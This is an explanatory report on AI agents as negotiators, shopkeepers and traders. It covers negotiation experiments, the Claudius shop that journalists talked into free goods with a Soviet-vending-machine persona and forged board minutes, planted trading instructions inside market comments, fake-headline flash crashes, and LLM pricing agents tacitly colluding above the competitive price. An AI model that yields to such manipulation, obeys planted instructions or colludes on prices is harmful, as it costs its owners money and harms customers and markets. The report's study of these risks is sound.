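People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price differences only move money between employees. The additional deals could be a joint gain, unless Opus agents bought items that Haiku agents would otherwise have bought.

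Most people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. After the experiment, employees ranked what they had bought and sold in the four runs, without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily arise by chance. The average fairness rating was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals.

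That doesn't establish that people can't tell, because with 28 people only a strong preference would have stood out. If the ends of the fairness scale stood for the buyer and the seller, Haiku's bad purchases and bad sales would also have pulled the average in opposite directions. Still, unlike these employees, who saw all four results side by side, a real customer who sells a bike for $38 normally has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65.

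A more capable agent isn't always a better bargainer. Project Deal compared two models from one company and found that the stronger one had an advantage, and Liang and Xu found a similar advantage within OpenAI's range. The pattern didn't hold between companies. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' best models, while Google's strongest model kept 48%.

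Capability mattered more for avoiding outright losses. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. A simple automatic profit check could catch these contracts without any information about the counterpart.

### A shop that gave away its stock

A counterpart can also mislead an agent about what the agent's own principal wants. In November 2025, a Claude-based agent named Claudius began running a snack shop in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. It was instructed to make a profit, and it ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Joanna Stern described the results in the Journal, and To Vima also ran her article.

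Claudius stuck to its rules while only a few people could message it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them sent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it had broken that rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

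The shop's operators switched Claudius from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. For a while, Claudius refused to lower prices. The journalist behind the Soviet story then produced fake minutes in which the company's board suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who eventually accepted it, and the shop made everything free again.

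Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers the same agents' work in the company's own offices, traces many of their problems to training that rewards being helpful. The agents made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". When customers acted in good faith, the shop had become much better at finding products and pricing them at a profit. Seller agents in the simulated car sales were also accommodating, but the buyers they dealt with did not spend hours trying to get the car for free.

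Persistence alone can defeat an agent that almost always refuses. If an agent turns down an outrageous request 99% of the time, the chance that at least one of 140 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^140, or about three in four. Even if it gives in only once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 13%. These figures assume that each attempt is independent, so they probably understate the risk. People learn from each refusal, and Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs think that the growing number of messages may have made Claudius lose track of its goals. Customers also have a reason to keep asking, since a refusal loses them only time and one success can make the whole stock free.

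The fake minutes differed from ordinary haggling because they changed what Claudius believed its owners wanted, not its view of its customers. An agent with better strategic awareness would have asked who gained from the document and noticed that it came from a customer who wanted free snacks. It would be more reliable to accept policy changes only through a channel that customers can't use.

In Anthropic's own offices, rules also seemed to work better than another layer of judgement. Making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price was among the most effective changes. Cash cut the number of discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it denied. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

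The newsroom was an unusually hard test because Anthropic wanted the journalists to look for weaknesses and the model had fewer safeguards than the company's public products. Determined people could persuade this agent to give away its stock, but ordinary customers may rarely try so hard. The journalists gained what the shop lost, so the giveaways were exploitation rather than a coordination failure between the shop and its customers.

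### Negotiations with real suppliers

For several years, companies have used software to negotiate with human suppliers. Walmart tested a chatbot in Canada on suppliers of goods it uses but doesn't resell, such as shopping carts. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a goal of 20%, and saved 1.5%, according to ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) quotes a later agreement rate of 68% from a November 2022 Harvard Business Review article.

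*Procurement in the Age of Automation*, an MIT Sloan Management Review study of several companies, reports larger savings. Pactum, the vendor of Walmart's software, also claims larger savings. One of its founders gave Fortune a range (2021), and Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* repeats another figure from the company.

| Reported benefit | Where | Basis |
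|---|---|---|
| 1.5% saved | Walmart's Canadian pilot | Pilot results, in ASCM |
| 5% or more in added value | Walmart International, over $7 billion of spending | Study, in MIT Sloan Management Review |
| 7–8% saved | Maersk, $1 billion of spending a year | Study, in MIT Sloan Management Review |
| 2.8–6.8% in profitability per deal | A large customer such as Walmart | Vendor's claim, in Fortune |
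| 3% saved on average | Walmart, 2,000 suppliers at once | Vendor's claim, in Fox Business |

None of these figures measures how well an AI agent understands a supplier. The study rightly compares automated with traditional negotiation, but its figures cover various kinds of automation. In the Canadian pilot, Walmart's buyers had not found it worthwhile to negotiate with such small suppliers, so the 1.5% is mostly a gain over not negotiating at all. The chatbot also offered largely fixed, standard terms, which requires little insight into the supplier. Even so, about a third of the suppliers didn't agree, which suggests that simulations are unrealistic when their suppliers almost never walk away.

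Claims about popularity are even harder to judge. Fox Business reports that roughly 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a person, and Pactum advertises 82%. If the surveys reached mainly suppliers who had completed a negotiation, they left out the people most likely to object.

In *FishBargain*, Kong, Han and colleagues (2025), who work for Alibaba, describe an agent that bargains for individual sellers on Xianyu, the company's second-hand marketplace. They report that thousands of sellers have tried it and that it helps them make more deals. An agent can make more deals by giving buyers bigger discounts, so a seller would also need to know the prices it agrees to.

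For the controlled experiments in *AI and Procurement*, Cui, Li and Zhang worked with a trading company to request quotes from suppliers on an online platform, sometimes as a person and sometimes as a chatbot. Suppliers quoted the chatbot higher prices when it gave no sign of using a smart algorithm to choose among them. Cui told Emory Business she had suspected that sellers might charge bots more because bots lack a human buyer's sincerity. The chatbot was asking for prices rather than bargaining, so the higher quotes came from what suppliers believed about the buyer.

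How an agent negotiates can also affect whether a supplier wants to deal with it again. *Brave New Procurement Deals* reports three experiments in which business students or professional negotiators played suppliers against a ChatGPT-based buyer. A competitive chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms and finished sooner, but suppliers trusted a collaborative one more, were more satisfied, and were more willing to do business again. Thunderbird's *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, a teaching case on the Walmart and Maersk pilots, likewise reports savings alongside difficulty in maintaining supplier relationships. A buyer that pushes hard for a slightly larger discount may have its orders filled after other customers' when goods are scarce.

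## Whether similar trading agents steady a market or destabilise it

Unlike a purchasing agent, which usually deals with one supplier at a time, a trading agent deals with the whole market and sees the other traders mostly through the price. If thousands of agents read the same news and draw the same conclusion, they may correct a wrong price within minutes, or they may all try to sell when hardly anyone wants to buy.

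### The Flash Crash of 2010

Trading programs together caused a market crash long before any of them used language models. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. According to Ross and colleagues, nearly $1 trillion of market value briefly vanished. US regulators later reconstructed the events from trading records.

To protect against falling prices, a fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions only briefly, bought many of the contracts at first. They avoid large positions, so they soon began reselling the contracts, often to each other. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than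 they sold.

All this trading raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. For example, if 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, although no new buyers have arrived.

As prices moved outside their normal range, many firms' systems paused automatically so that people could check the data. Some market makers quoted much worse prices, and others withdrew. With few real offers left, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The futures price stopped falling after the exchange's automatic safeguard halted trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

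The main programs did what their designers intended. The economist Andrei Kirilenko and his colleagues found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. A rule to sell a fixed share of the volume makes sense if high volume means many willing buyers, and a rule to keep positions small makes sense if someone else will take the contracts. The crash was a coordination failure because each rule would have worked if the other programs had acted differently.

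Ross and colleagues cite the crash as an example of algorithms with similar rules failing together. That description fits the high-frequency traders, but the program that started the selling followed a quite different rule. A market can therefore crash because its traders follow similar rules or because their different rules interact badly.

### How much averaging can remove

When agents' errors are partly correlated, averaging removes only some of the error. Ross and colleagues give a formula for how much error remains. It applies to the part of each agent's order that the gap between the price and the true value doesn't explain.

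Let *s*² be the variance of one agent's remainder, a measure of how widely it varies. Let *r* be the average correlation between two agents' remainders, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. With *N* agents, the variance of the average remainder is

(1 − *r*)*s*²/*N* + *rs*²

Squaring the sum of the *N* remainders produces *N* terms that average *s*², one for each agent, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms that average *rs*², one for each ordered pair of different agents. Dividing by *N*² and rearranging gives the formula. As *N* grows, (1 − *r*)*s*²/*N* shrinks towards zero, but *rs*², which Ross and colleagues call the floor, stays the same.

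In their experiment, *s*² was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so *r* was a little under one half.

| Number of agents | Variance of the average, as measured | Variance if agents were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.00002 |

Ten of these agents cancel out each other's quirks about as well as two independent agents would, and a thousand do little better. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an even lower figure from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

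### Whether better models are more alike

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 market scenarios, which differed in the gap between price and true value, the recent trend, the size of price swings and analysts' views. They then compared the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models. The remainders matched more closely in pairs of more capable models, and this held for both of the general capability tests they used. Having the same developer made no significant difference.

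The 21 pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would, because each model appears in six of them. One weak, erratic model would produce six poorly matched pairs, which an ordinary significance test would treat as independent.

The result about developers is weaker still. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of those include only three pairs from the same company, which is too few to establish that the developer doesn't matter. They nevertheless conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause of correlated behaviour. They also cite Elliot Kim and others, who studied more than 350 models, found roughly 60% agreement on wrong answers and attributed it to shared architectures. If that explanation is right, using models with different designs might help.

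A higher correlation also doesn't necessarily mean a higher floor. Suppose two weak models share habits with a variance of 0.010, and each adds random variation of its own with a variance of 0.030. Their correlation is 0.010/0.040, or 0.25. Two stronger models have the same shared habits but add random variation of only 0.010, so their correlation is 0.50. The floor is 0.010 in both cases. The stronger models are more correlated only because they have less random variation, and a large market of them would be no riskier than a large market of the weak ones.

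Ross and colleagues report a single floor for the whole group of models, so their results don't show that the floor is higher for the more capable ones.

### When the shared information is right or wrong

Ross and colleagues next simulated a market for a single share. Its true value started at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one model. Each copy saw recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a noisy estimate of the true value. The researchers measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

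The tracking error fell steadily as AI traders replaced random ones. When all the traders were AI agents, it was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini, the least capable of the three, had the lowest error because it placed the largest orders for a given gap. Ross and colleagues also report that AI traders improved the average but made the worst moments less stable.

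This was an easy test because the agents received an estimate of the true value and only had to trade towards it. Investors in a real market have to work out that value themselves, and they could make the same mistake in doing so.

In another version, every agent also read eight market comments each round. When the comments were neutral or conflicted with each other, the AI traders still kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. When all eight claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high, the tracking error rose with the share of AI traders. With only AI traders in the market, the error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

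The misleading comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower figure. Suppose the true value is $120 and the price is $100. An agent should buy, but if it takes 25–30% off its $120 estimate, it gets $84–90 and sells. Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the neutral comments, all three models' orders did so every time.

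Knowing that agents follow such instructions is useful because an attacker could plant them. The experiment is weaker evidence about how agents react to ordinary bad news, and it hardly tests whether capable models are dangerous because they think alike. All the agents read the same instruction, so even very different models would have made the same mistake if they obeyed it. Every simulated market also contained only one model, and the researchers ran each condition three times with comments and five times without.

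### One false headline

Wang and Saxena tested how agents respond to a false report that doesn't tell them what to do. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash whether to buy, sell or hold when they owned 300 shares in a company. Some prompts included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. With the report, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time. They nearly always sold the whole position.

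Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading with up to 800 agents that behaved as these models had. The share's true value stayed at $100, and other traders bought when the price fell below it. Without agents, the headline lowered the price by only 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash, which they define as a fall of at least 5%, in 2% of runs. With 200, the market crashed in 92% of runs. With 300 or more agents, it crashed in every run, whichever model the agents used.

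The damage came largely from the speed of the selling. Someone who sells 120,000 shares evenly over ten minutes sells 200 a second. The traders who watch the true value buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below it, so they can absorb these sales once the price has fallen by about $2.50. Four hundred agents also hold 120,000 shares between them, but each reconsiders its position every four minutes. If they all sell within that time, they sell 500 shares a second, and the price must fall by more than $6 before the buyers can keep up. In the simulation it fell by about $9.60, partly because each sale moved the price further once the market had become volatile.

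When prices fell without a headline, Luna didn't trade, DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes sold and sometimes bought. The table gives the average of the largest price falls.

| Traders | Fake headline | 120,000 shares sold over ten minutes | Crash like the one in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna agents | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
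| 400 DeepSeek agents | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 Gemini agents | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |

Four hundred identical Luna agents did not worsen either of the other two shocks. Similarity amplifies a model's tendencies, so it is harmless if the model does nothing when prices fall but dangerous if it sells.

Wang and Saxena's agents saw little besides recent prices, their own position and the headline, and they couldn't look for confirmation. The researchers also chose how easily the market could absorb sales. With twice as much buying from the traders who watch the true value, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, though 400 still did. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 agent accounts Robinhood had reported by September 2026. But to have the same effect, those 1,500 customers would all have to own the same share and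 let the same model decide.

To crash the market, the agents would also have to sell at about the same time. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own interval between decisions, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 agents still crashed it in 97%. Splitting each sale into smaller orders also meant that a crash took more agents, but it could still happen.

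Much other research on trading agents can't detect this danger. Xia and colleagues call market impact, the effect of an agent's own orders on the price, one of the field's main bottlenecks. Only 47 of the 80 trading studies they surveyed reported explicit transaction costs, which are much easier to include in a test than other traders' reactions.

### Whether a mixture of models is safer

Ross and colleagues examined mixed markets only in theory. They divide the variance of an agent's remainder into a part that all agents share (*p*), a part that only agents with the same kind of model share (*a*), and a part that is the agent's own. In a large market with *k* equally common kinds of model, the floor is *p* + *a*/*k*. If *p* is 3 and *a* is 4, the floor is 7 with one kind of model and 4 with four kinds, and it cannot go below 3 however many kinds there are.

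Mixing models therefore helps only with the habits that differ between them. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, most of the behaviour all the agents shared came from their identical starting portfolios, which made them run out of cash or shares at similar times. Real investors start with different portfolios, so their agents may have less in common. False news that reaches everyone would still affect every kind of model at once.

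Wang and Saxena's results fit this account. When they mixed their three models equally, the fake headline caused a crash in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400. All three models tend to sell on the headline, so mixing them made no difference. In the scenario resembling the 2010 crash, 400 mixed agents deepened the fall to 12.8%, while DeepSeek alone deepened it to 17.3%.

However, the three single-model markets average 12.4%, so the mixture did no better than that average. It was safer than DeepSeek alone only because a third of its agents used Luna, and a market of only Luna agents would have been even safer. A regulator who required variety might therefore replace some of the steadiest agents with less steady ones.

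Giving agents different personalities had similarly mixed effects. Wang and Saxena told agents that they were trading for different kinds of investor, such as a cautious retiree or a day trader. With 200 DeepSeek agents, this reduced the share of runs in which the headline caused a crash from 93% to 4%. But some of the agents given new personalities followed trends and sold when prices fell. With these agents in a market of 400 Luna agents, the ten-minute sale of 120,000 shares caused a flash crash in every run, whereas it had never caused one without the personalities.

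Variety is more valuable if some of the agents verify the news. The researchers also replayed old hoaxes, including a false report of explosions at the White House that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases. Luna nearly always kept its shares, usually because the report was unconfirmed. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the post named Barack Obama, but in 96% when the researchers changed his name to "the President". It had probably recognised a famous hoax and was no better at spotting a new one.

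### Halts and loss limits

The simplest protection is to stop trading for a while, as the exchange did in 2010. Wang and Saxena compared how several rules for doing this affected the market of 400 DeepSeek agents. The table again gives the average of the largest price falls.

| Rule | Fake headline | 120,000 shares sold over ten minutes | Crash like the one in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
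| US exchanges' trading pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| An agent must stop trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| All agents' orders freeze after a sudden fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| A second source must confirm the news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

US exchanges limit how far a large company's share price can move from its average over the previous five minutes. In the simulation, the limit was 5%, and trading paused for five minutes if the price stayed at the limit for 15 seconds. Trading never paused after the fake headline in any of 300 runs. The agents' sales were spread over about four minutes and pulled the average down along with the price.

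Freezing orders worked better because it responded to a sharp fall within a single minute, without waiting for a model's output. It also caused false alarms, halting the DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and the Gemini agents 2.4 times in an hour without any shock. A less sensitive trigger caused fewer halts and still kept price falls close to those in a market without agents, provided the loss limits also applied.

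A loss limit can protect a market or destabilise it, depending on what an agent does when it reaches the limit. An agent that stops trading adds nothing to the fall in price. Under a common arrangement called a stop-loss, the agent automatically sells its shares, which pushes the price down until other agents reach their own limits and sell too. When Wang and Saxena tested stop-losses, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. An investor who tests a stop-loss on a single agent would not see this effect.

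None of these rules requires better models, and faster ones can make a crash worse. When the DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four, the 2010-style crash deepened to 35.9%. With the loss limits and the freeze in place, the fall stayed at about 9.2%.

### The Bank of England's work in 2026

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Thirteen months later, he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder to find someone willing to trade (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

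In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) told a conference in Sintra that agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike to the same triggers. She asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose a specific rule, and the speech was more tentative than the June headlines about a "market meltdown" suggest. She also asked whether agents' own goals could include public policy aims.

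It's unclear how soon new rules might follow. Seers reports in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* that the speech signalled a need for AI-specific rules, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. In September, however, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote that regulation was not "the right place to start". The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* quotes him as saying that understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention" must come first.

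To gain that understanding, the Bank is now working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, on a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the researchers will compare these agents with rule-based programs and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. Ross and colleagues compared AI traders only with random ones, so it remains unknown whether language models act more alike than the programs they might replace.

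Professional firms still do little trading with the agents that worry the Bank of England. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said in July that trading firms used the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, but that this could change if agents start to outperform traditional models in tests. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes a survey of financial firms that the Bank and another UK regulator published in October. In that survey, 22% of firms used agents with some conditional autonomy and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover agents used for any purpose, so the share of firms that let agents trade is probably smaller.

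The Bank's November assessment also considered agents that move people's savings. If many customers tell their agents to find the best interest rate and a rival bank raises its rate, the agents will move the money, and the customers' old bank may lose deposits in an hour that would once have taken several weeks to leave. Business Quarter reports that the Bank expects such pressures could arise even when every agent works as intended.

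### Trading against copies of oneself

An agent that knows many copies of itself hold the same share has a selfish reason to be careful. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, investors with 400 agents lost 5.2% of their holdings after the fake headline, and they would have lost nothing by holding on. Even when the news was true and the share was worth 8% less, they did worse than if they had held, because their agents pushed the price well below the new value and sold many of the shares at those prices.

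Suppose 400 copies of a trading agent each own a block of the same shares. The price is $100, bad news has reduced the true value to $95, and each copy that sells lowers the price by 5 cents. If all 400 sell at once and receive the final price, they get $80 a share. They would do better if each sold with a probability of one in four. About 100 would then sell, and the price would end up near $95. No copy could gain by switching between selling and holding, because both would be worth about $95 a share.

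To choose that probability, an agent has to know how many copies there are. If it believes there are only 100, it expects a price of $95 even if they all sell, so it sells. The other 399 reason the same way, and the price falls to $80.

A price limit achieves the same result without this knowledge. Each agent can offer to sell only at $95 or more. If the orders go through one by one, about 100 agents sell before the price falls to $95, and the others keep their shares. As in a second-price auction, an agent needs only its own estimate of what the shares are worth.

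Neither method helps if the copies share a false estimate. If they all believe the shares are worth $70, they will all sell, and the price will fall to $80. But an agent that knows about its copies can at least avoid making the error worse. A falling price normally suggests that other traders have learned something bad. If the sellers are copies that have read the same headline, the fall contains no new information and the agent shouldn't lower its estimate further, though in practice it can rarely see who is selling.

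There is little evidence on whether today's models would make such adjustments. Neither Ross and colleagues nor Wang and Saxena told their agents who else was trading. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents some of this information in a simulated year of trading with 32 agents and four older models. Every ten trading days, each agent learned how many of the others traded on price trends and how many on company accounts, and could switch styles. Half of the agents had instructions that encouraged them to follow the majority.

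Those instructions had a statistically significant effect in only one of the four models. With four tests, at least one such result would occur by chance about one time in five. The results suggest that trading agents may act alike mainly because they share models and information, and less because they imitate each other. Li and colleagues did not test whether agents would ignore a warning about copies of themselves. Their agents also traded at historical prices, so joining a crowd never made their trades more expensive.

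Strategic awareness can't help indebted funds once falling prices force them to sell. It would be more useful beforehand, because a fund that expects to have to sell at the same time as its rivals has a good reason to borrow less.

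## Whether AI traders reach a competitive price or keep prices above it

In their simulated share market, Ross and colleagues told the AI traders roughly what the share was worth. In most markets, traders don't have this information and have to find the right price by dealing with each other. AI traders may fail to find it and miss deals that would have suited both sides. AI sellers may also discover that they earn more by keeping the price too high.

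### How a double auction finds a price that nobody knows

Struski and colleagues put AI agents in a double auction with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The buyers' maximum prices ranged from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, and so did the sellers' minimum prices. Each trader knew only its own limit and could trade one unit per round.

At $2.50, eight sellers would sell but only four buyers would buy, so the leftover sellers have a reason to ask for less. At $1.50, there are eight buyers and only four sellers, so the leftover buyers have a reason to offer more. The numbers match only at $2.00, which economists call the competitive price, with six on each side. No trader can calculate this price, because each would need to know the other 21 limits, but their offers can still move the price towards it.

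At that price, the traders together gain $7.50 a round. Five trades are enough to produce this gain, because the sixth is between a buyer and a seller who both have a limit of $2.00 and gain nothing. The total also depends on who trades. If the $3.25 buyer deals with a $2.25 seller and a $1.75 buyer deals with the $0.75 seller, the two trades produce a combined gain of $2.00. A single trade between the $3.25 buyer and the $0.75 seller would produce $2.50.

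In 1962, Vernon Smith's human traders came close to the competitive price of $2.00 in a market with this design. Their average price rose from $1.80 in the first round to $2.03 in the fifth, when a typical trade was about 7 cents away from the competitive price.

People may not need much insight to trade efficiently. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with programs that made random offers, constrained only by a budget limit that prevented them from trading at a loss. Prices varied more than they do among human traders, but these markets still captured nearly all of the possible gains from trade.

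Struski and colleagues' market helps to show why. If a seller asks $2.00 and each buyer bids a random amount between zero and its own limit, a buyer with a $3.25 limit has a 38% chance of bidding enough, one with a $2.25 limit has an 11% chance, and one with a $1.75 limit has no chance. The buyers who value the good most therefore tend to trade first, and nobody holds out for a better price. This outcome comes mostly from the market's rules, as no trader knows anything about the others.

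### Three markets of AI traders

Struski and colleagues ran ten markets for each of three models. Each market had five rounds of up to 300 turns. On each turn, the software picked a random trader, which could improve on its own side's best offer, accept the other side's best offer, or do nothing. The last column of the table shows how far a typical trade was from $2.00, as a percentage.

| Traders | Trades per round | Share of possible gains | Average price, first and last round | Typical distance from $2.00, first and last round |
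|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2–3.8 | 36–67% | $2.00, $1.82 | 20.1%, 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3–5.4 | 58–83% | $1.94, $2.24 | 24.7%, 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5–6.2 | 79–91% | $2.33, $2.13 | 27.6%, 11.7% |
| People (Smith) | 5–7 | not given | $1.80, $2.03 | 11.8%, 3.5% |

None of the models matched people, and only GPT-5.4 mini clearly improved from round to round. The human figures are a weak benchmark because they seem to come from a single session, but later experiments with people also found that prices moved towards the competitive price.

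GPT-5.4 lost gains by trading too little. GPT-5.4 mini made enough trades, so most of its losses probably came from the wrong traders dealing with each other. It averaged 6.2 trades in the last round, and more than six are possible only if a trader who would have stayed out at $2.00 makes a trade.

Surprisingly, the smallest model did best. Struski and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of size, and a comparison of three models, two from the same company, can't show much about it. A difference in how the models bid explains the result better.

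### When both sides wait

GPT-5.4 agents usually improved an offer by a single cent, and they rarely traded until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed. If the best bid is $1.60 and the best ask is $2.40, closing the gap takes 80 one-cent steps. If a similar gap opens after each trade, a round of 300 turns has room for three trades, which is about as many as the GPT-5.4 agents made.

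Waiting can make sense for a single trader. A buyer with a limit of $2.50 gains 30 cents by accepting an ask of $2.20, and would gain 50 cents at $2.00. Holding out for $2.00 is worthwhile if the chance of getting it is above 60%, which it may be if sellers are in a hurry. But if the sellers are also waiting for the buyers to give in, the round ends without a trade and both sides get nothing.

Strategic awareness could prevent this coordination failure. A buyer that noticed sellers were moving their prices a cent at a time would accept $2.20, and the seller would gain too.

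The agents' instructions said that a round would end after a certain number of orders but didn't give the number. The record of past offers showed the turn on which each was made, though, so an agent could have estimated the deadline after the first round. GPT-5.4 doesn't appear to have learned from this record, since it made 2.6 trades in the first round and 2.2 in the fourth.

GPT-5.4 mini did better because its buyers were less patient. More than 90% of its sellers' improvements were a single cent, but nearly 40% of its buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents. These larger improvements closed deals and also explain why prices were above $2.00. Gemini agents would accept an offer across a gap of about 50 cents, but their prices varied widely.

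Struski and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might have traded more if the rounds had been longer. The number of lost trades therefore depends on the 300-turn limit and is a poor guide to how many a real exchange would lose. They argue that until a slow market settles, it is less efficient and its prices are less trustworthy. That matters most where conditions change before the traders finish haggling.

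### How sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

The opposite worry is that AI sellers will understand each other well enough to keep prices above the competitive level. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows how this could happen in a market where four firms sell similar products that cost 1.00 each to make. The firms set their prices at the same time in every round. If each firm charges what is best for it given the others' prices, they all charge 1.33. A single owner maximising the four firms' joint profit would charge 2.05.

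At 2.05, each firm earns 0.20 a round. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14, and each of the others falls to 0.08. If the others then respond by charging 1.33, every firm earns 0.08 a round, which is 0.12 less than at 2.05. The cut is still profitable if this lasts one round, but over two rounds the firm loses 0.24, more than the 0.14 it gained. A firm that expects at least two rounds of retaliation therefore does better to keep its price at 2.05.

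Economists call this tacit collusion because the firms keep the price up without discussing it. Tacit collusion depends on predicting how rivals will respond, which the models playing rock-paper-scissors showed little sign of doing.

Much of the early evidence came from Q-learning, in which a program starts with no knowledge and learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward in each situation. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning pricing programs settled above the competitive price. Lee recounts that when one program cut its price, the other punished it and then returned to the high price.

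Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, cite a similar result in financial trading. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that speculators using Q-learning could sustain profits above the competitive level. Speculators who know that a share is underpriced earn more as a group if each buys slowly, because heavy buying quickly raises the price to the share's true value. But each speculator, much like each of the four firms, could gain at the others' expense by breaking this pattern and buying more. If they all hold back, the price stays too low for longer and the traders who sell to them lose money.

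Other economists suspect that some of these results come from poor learning. A program may stop experimenting before it learns that undercutting is profitable, and then it will keep its price high even if rivals would not retaliate against a price cut. Q-learning also needs a long training period, which makes it impractical for many firms.

Some evidence comes from real markets, though it concerns conventional pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted such software but not when only one had.

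### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues tested whether language models would keep prices high without any special training. Two GPT-4 agents each set one firm's price for 300 rounds. They saw both firms' past prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation or revealing that the competitor was also a program. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that would maximise the firms' joint profit was 1.92.

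The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One warned against actions "which undermine profitability", and the other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level in both cases. They averaged 1.69 with the hint about selling more and were higher with the profitability warning, where total profits came close to the maximum. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the profitability warning, and the price averaged 1.79.

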